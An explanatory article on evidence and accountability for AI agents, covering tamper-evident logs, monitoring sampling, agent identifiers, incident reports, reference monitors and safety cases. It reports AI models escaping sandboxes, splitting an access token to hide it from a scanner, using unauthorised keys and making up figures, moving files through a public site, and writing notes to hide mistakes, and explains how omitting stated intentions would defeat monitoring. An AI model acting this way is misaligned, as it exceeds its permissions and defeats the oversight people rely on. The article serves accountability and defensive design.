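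| System prompt | Version 41 |
| Data used | Medicines list of 1 February; the patient's own record |
| Checks | Dose filter, version 9: ran, passed. Privacy filter, version 4: ran, passed |
| Latest change | System prompt 41, written by R. Shah, approved by L. Ortiz, 2 March, 17:40 |

If the reply contained a wrong dose, investigators would see that the software firm had changed the system prompt the evening before. They could ask the model the same question several times under versions 40 and 41 of the prompt to see whether the change made the error more likely. They could also ask Shah why she made the change. xAI has published Grok's system prompts since an employee's unauthorised change in 2025, but a published prompt doesn't prove which version the service was using at 14:07.

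The service should log a filter's result even when the filter finds nothing wrong. Otherwise the log would look the same whether the filter had passed the reply or someone had switched it off.

A company has a financial reason to switch checks off. OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). To save money, OpenAI screens much of its models' activity with cheap classifiers and sends suspicious cases to an AI reviewer. A random 5 percent of the activity that passes this screen also gets further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Frontier training runs and employees' use of the coding tool Codex go straight to the reviewer.

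That random sample could help outsiders estimate how many violations the first screen missed. If reviewers examined 500,000 sampled items and confirmed 50 violations, the screen had probably missed about 1,000 in total, plus any that the reviewers also missed. The sample is much less useful for catching a single event. One break-in that passed the screen would have only a 5 percent chance of further review, while if 60 passed, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one was picked.

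### A log that exposes tampering

After an accident, a company could edit its records. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which blocks later changes. This would help OpenAI's investigators, especially if an agent tried to hide what it had done. An outsider would still have to trust that OpenAI had set up the storage properly and handed over the original files.

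A tamper-evident log doesn't stop anyone from editing a record, but it lets outsiders detect the edit. Web browsers already depend on such logs through Certificate Transparency, a public system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity. It uses the same kind of hash tree that can fingerprint training data. With eight records, it works as follows:

1. The operator hashes the records in pairs up to one top hash, signs it and gives it to several outsiders.
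2. To prove later that record 3 is in the log, it hands over the record with three hashes: one for record 4, one for the pair 1–2 and one for the group 5–8.
3. The checker combines these in order and compares the result with the top hash.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of a million records therefore needs about 20 hashes, because 2 to the power 20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

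If the operator altered record 3, the top hash would no longer match. The operator can also prove, with a similarly short list of hashes, that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. It could still cheat by giving the regulator one top hash and the hospital another, so the regulator and the hospital need a way to compare the hashes they receive.

No one can tell from the log that an event was never recorded. If the software firm left out the reply with the wrong dose, the proofs for the other million replies would still be valid. Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because major browsers reject a new public certificate unless it comes with a log operator's signed promise to include it in the log. A website can obtain an unlogged certificate, but most of its visitors would see a warning.

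The hospital could copy this by setting its software to display only replies with a signed log receipt. For agents, the internet gateway could refuse any request without a receipt, but that would work only if nothing could get around the gateway. In July, OpenAI's agents got online through an unknown flaw in an internal proxy, a server that fetched software packages for them, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* explains.

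An operator can also deliberately log a false entry. If the service writes "dose filter: ran, passed" when the filter was off, the tree will preserve that entry. Attestation of the software that writes the entries would make this harder.

### Privacy and logging

Patients tell a chatbot about pregnancies, addictions and infections, and a permanent store of those messages would attract thieves and perhaps the police. The shared log needs only hashes of the messages. But anyone can hash a predictable message such as "Am I pregnant?" and look for a match, so the hospital should add a long random number to each record before hashing it and keep that number secret.

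When the retention period ends, the hospital can delete both the message and the random number. The tree still works, and nobody can recover the message from the hash. But if a patient discovers two years later that a wrong dose damaged her liver, the evidence will be gone.

A sensible compromise would be to keep settings and check results for years, since they reveal little about the patient, and to delete messages much sooner unless someone has complained. The case for keeping full records is stronger when an agent acts on other people's computers. The owners never agreed to take part, and without a record of the agent's exact commands they may not know what it copied or changed.

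The Tribune reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal Codex traffic. An engineer might use Codex to check figures for a complaint about her manager's safety decisions, so that manager should not be able to read the flagged transcripts.

### Who answers for what

Suppose a patient asks the hospital's agent for an appointment this week, "whatever it takes", and the agent breaks into a neighbouring clinic's calendar to find one. Each party can blame another, because the developer trained the model, the software firm connected it to booking systems, the hospital gave it a login, and the patient typed the request.

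*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this split in real products. HubSpot, for example, sells tools for building business agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that responsibility may not clearly fall on any single party, and that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers.

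A reasonable starting point is that each party answers for what it can change:

- The developer answers for the model's tendency to get around obstacles, and for warning customers about it.
- The software firm answers for the instructions, the tools and the limits on each tool.
- The hospital answers for the data and logins it grants, and for having someone who can stop the agent.
- The patient answers for deliberate misuse, but hardly for a figure of speech.

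The law already divides some duties in this way. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* points out that the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for deployers, and that data-protection law holds organisations responsible for how they use personal data. A hospital could not satisfy a regulator by saying that its vendor had supplied an aligned model.

The division works only if each party records its own part. If the hospital can't show which login it gave the agent, the software firm will say the hospital gave the agent too much access, and nobody will be able to prove otherwise.

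### What agents disclose

The Index covers 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each one in public documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
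| Document a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Show users a detailed trace of actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Publish stable details by which websites can recognise the agent | 7 |
| Imitate an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Sign their requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish no internal safety results | 25 |

Some companies may have safeguards that they never published, and the figures are almost a year old, which is a long time for this kind of product. Even so, a hospital choosing an agent from this list could not have learned much about its safety, because only four of the 30 had a system card covering the agent itself as well as the underlying model.

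Staufer and colleagues found that on some business platforms, a customer could not stop one agent without stopping every agent or withdrawing the whole deployment. A hospital using such a platform might have to shut down its appointment system to stop one agent from reading a clinic's calendar.

### Identifiers for agents

ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. OpenAI attaches a digital signature to each request the agent sends to a website, and the website checks the signature against a public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not who asked for it or whether that person had permission.

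Researchers want identifiers to carry more information than that. Alan Chan and others, whom Staufer and colleagues cite, proposed IDs for AI systems in 2024. An identifier could work like a car's number plate. The clinic would see a code, which a registrar could link to the developer, the hospital and a contact person. The clinic would not need the patient's name, and the registrar could require a good reason before naming the hospital.

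With signed requests, Australian government staff could have searched the Medicare portal's records for visits by OpenAI's agents as soon as they read about the Hugging Face attack, instead of waiting until September for OpenAI's email.

Deployers have a reason not to identify their agents, because many websites block automated visitors. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser agent did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for someone works just like a human assistant, so it may ignore a site's instructions to automated visitors. Websites can't exclude agents that look like people.

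Identifiers are also weakest in the case that matters most here, when an agent has escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment it is supposed to run in). Such an agent may well send requests through a route that adds no signature. Websites cannot simply refuse unsigned requests, because people's browsers don't sign theirs either. Identifiers would mostly help sort out mistakes by agents still under their deployer's control.

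### Reporting what went wrong

An activity record shows what one agent did, and an incident report lets other companies learn from it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 with six incident reports, sets out a procedure for them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can flag a case and ask for public disclosure, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. Each report describes what happened, any harm and how the company found out.

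Two of the six cases directly concern the promise about agents. In one, a model searched for exposed access keys to another service, used one without authorisation, and made up figures when it couldn't retrieve them. OpenAI discovered the 15 May incident ten days later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. In the other, agents that couldn't open one another's files passed a spreadsheet through a public file-sharing site, although their task allowed only local files. A badly configured file system had made this more likely.

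OpenAI warned that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs, but Mediafax gives a rate for one of them. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote notes telling itself to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. OpenAI detected this in 2.15 percent of the notes it monitored, compared with 0.27 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't verify either number, and the monitor may have missed cases, but the comparison is better evidence of progress than another anecdote would be.

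OpenAI conducts what it calls a "Large Investigation" for complex cases that affect outsiders, and it says the Hugging Face attack would have qualified, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI also noted that there is no industry-wide framework for disclosing such cases, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*. Without a common definition of an incident, a company that reports more incidents than another may have had fewer.

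### Controls around the model, or a better model

People who build such controls disagree about how much a well-behaved model can contribute. The Next Web's opinion piece argues that governance has to come from the systems around the model. Even a perfectly aligned model can't provide a record of who used it, on what data and under whose policy, because those are facts about the deployment.

The argument borrows a test from a 1972 US Air Force study of computer security. The study defined a reference monitor, the component that decides whether to allow an action, and set three conditions for trusting one: nobody can tamper with it, every action has to pass through it, and it is small enough for people to verify completely. A language model meets none of these conditions, because text in a document can override its instructions, nothing forces every action to pass through it, and nobody can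 verify billions of weights.

The proposed remedy is a small program between the model and everything it can affect. If the model tries to open the neighbouring clinic's calendar, the program checks the agent's permissions, finds that they cover only the hospital's own calendar, blocks the request and logs it. The program doesn't have to judge the model's reasons. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, restricts a model in roughly this way, and its security guarantees hold even if an attacker can manipulate the model.

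OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) suggests that controls outside a model, such as a sandbox, can be hard to rely on. It describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. Staff told the model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, but it followed the experiment's public instructions instead. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results to GitHub.

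In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when it ran the program, which kept the whole token hidden from the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that checks the entire sequence of actions and can pause the session, and by training the model to retain its instructions for longer.

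The token case is weaker evidence against outer controls than it seems. The scanner looked for suspicious text, which a clever model can disguise, but a strict permission check would have denied access to the server whatever the token looked like. The GitHub case is more troubling because the sandbox was supposed to be this kind of strict barrier, and it had a flaw. A real research cluster contains far more software than anyone can verify completely.

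A model that keeps trying can get past a control that stops almost every attempt. If an outer control stops 99.9 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, a model that tries a thousand different ways has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63), compared with 0.1 percent for a single attempt. Making the model less inclined to keep trying can therefore reduce the risk more than a modest improvement to the control.

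Monitoring also depends on what the model writes in its reasoning. The model that split the token wrote that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model is easier to monitor if it states an intention to cheat. A model that had learned to omit such statements would defeat much of the monitoring without attacking it.

During training, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitors and gives models no live internet access. An agent without any access would be safe but of little use, so once employees start using a model for real work, it may reach the wider internet, Slack and the company's code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour.

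Each side is right about a different claim. An outsider needs records from outside the model to know what an agent did, however good the model is. But a permission list can't show whether an agent with broad permissions will use them properly. The hospital's agent may be allowed to send email, for example, but no small program can determine whether a particular email to a patient is a good idea.

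### Evidence that a threshold governed a decision

To show that it applied a capability threshold, a company needs a record written before it knew how the decision would turn out. The record should contain the threshold as worded at the time, the dated test results with a hash of the tested weights, the name of the person who decided, and any objections with the replies to them.

The public record of the decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra includes an executive's name and her reasons, but no scores, pass mark or date. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

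It also isn't clear that any written threshold applied. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, but Jain described bad behaviour. Altman described the decision as a normal business one, because users would not have liked the model. A dated record could show whether a safety rule stopped the release or OpenAI chose not to ship a poor product.

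### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The company then has to show that a model is safe, and critics don't have to prove that it is dangerous.

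The easiest safety argument to make is that a model lacks the ability to do serious damage. Anthropic researchers wrote in 2024 that it was not yet obvious how to rule out certain threats once models have sophisticated strategic abilities. OpenAI's agents have already broken into other organisations, so OpenAI can no longer argue that they lack the ability to do so. It has to argue that they won't try, that they can't escape containment, or that someone would stop them in time.

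On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. For the promise about agents, a simplified case might contain three claims:

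- *Training does not reward break-ins.* The evidence would be reviews of the training tasks and of how the graders scored attempts to cheat.
- *Agents cannot get out.* The evidence would be attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to escape, with every hole found and fixed.
- *If one gets out, staff will stop it before it does harm.* The evidence would be the measured times for raising an alert, reviewing it and shutting the run down.

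Events have tested two of these claims. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS system (the service that translates website names into addresses). That disproved the second claim for OpenAI's setup at the time. The evidence for the third claim was better. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune. OpenAI has since built a central control that it says can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though someone still has to give that order. Those figures come from OpenAI.

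The guidelines also cover how people decide whether a training run can go ahead. The fullest account is 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. After a team finishes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

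If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a new problem, such as a security hole, that could invalidate a run's safety case, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety cases, and auditors should get enough access to check them. The senior person in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and safety counts in performance reviews.

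A dated dissent report would have helped with the GPT-4o release by showing what the uneasy testers said, who read it and why OpenAI went ahead. But whoever writes a dissent report works for the same company as the people who want the run to continue, and may later need their support for a promotion. OpenAI could let one of its embedded evaluators write some of the reports. It could also publish how many cases reviewers have sent back or vetoed, because a veto that nobody uses may be a formality.

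卜 reports that OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines internally. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public deployment. In November, OpenAI wrote that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, which leaves open who decides when the group does not review them.

Legal duties don't clearly fill that gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, applies its risk assessments to externally deployed models. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The framework might not cover an agent that escapes from a test before the model is deployed.

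### Dating a decision without publishing it

A company may have good reasons to keep a safety case secret, since a list of weaknesses in its defences would help an attacker. Before the run begins, it can still add the document's hash to a tamper-evident log that outsiders watch. This proves that the document existed by then, and lets a regulator that later obtains it check that nobody has rewritten it.

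A dishonest company could log two safety cases, one for approving the run and one for rejecting it, and later produce whichever looked better. To prevent this, each run should have a number in the log, and each number should have only one current decision, with later revisions linked to it. Someone also has to check that every run has a number. An employee who knows of an unnumbered run may have legal protection for reporting it.

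The threshold should be something outsiders can measure. On 1 December 2026, reports described a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set threshold. Altman and Brockman favour using perplexity (how well a model predicts text), combined with other tests. But OpenAI calculated its published perplexity scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and its chief scientist concedes that such scores are hard to compare between companies. The scores also don't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. An auditor could solve the checking problem by running an agreed text through every company's model, but the scores would still be hard to compare and would still leave out the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

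### One promise through five layers

For chips and data centres, the promise about agents depends on the network. A diagram of the intended connections is poor evidence, because OpenAI's agents escaped in July and September through connections nobody meant them to use. Traffic records kept by the cloud company would be better. For training, an evaluator would look for tasks that reward break-ins or have no legitimate solution, like many of the tasks OpenAI's agents discussed before the July attack.

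The service's records would show whether monitors covered the agent, and the deployer's records would show which systems the agent had permission to use. The owner of another system can compare those records with its own logs. Hugging Face traced the July attack that way, although two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. An investigator would look in the company's decision records for decisions like the one on 27 June, when on-call staff at OpenAI saw an alert and advised that the run did not need to stop.

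Good evidence at one layer can depend on evidence at another. A perfect log of the model service is no help if the agent ran on a cluster it doesn't cover, so an auditor needs a complete list of clusters before trusting the log. OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring limited access to its persistent model. That may have been accurate for that model in internal use, but on the same day OpenAI linked its agents in a separate hacking test to the Hugging Face attack.

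| Layer | Claim | Evidence needed | Who could check | Readiness | What must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Machines that run agents have no route to outside systems | Traffic records, a list of all clusters, results of escape tests | The cloud company, or an inspector on site | Traffic records work now; signed records from chips are only a proposal | That the list of clusters is complete |
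| Training run and weights | Training did not reward break-ins | Training tasks, scores, transcripts, hash of the tested weights | An embedded evaluator | Pilot at OpenAI | That the tests resemble real tasks |
| Model service | Monitors covered everything the agents did | Versions, settings, changes and the result of every check, in a tamper-evident log | An auditor; customers, for their own receipts | The log technology works now; OpenAI has recommended write-once storage for training transcripts | That nothing bypassed the log and the entries are true |
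| Applications and agents | Each agent used only the systems on its list | Permissions, a record of each action, signed requests, the other system's logs | The deployer, and the owners of the systems visited | One of 30 agents signed its requests at the end of 2025 | That an escaped agent leaves traces someone will notice |
| The company's decisions | Staff stopped the work when the evidence called for it | Dated alerts and tests, named decision-maker, dissent, safety case | The board's committee, an auditor or a regulator | OpenAI is introducing it for some training | That the records are complete and reviewers are willing to say no |
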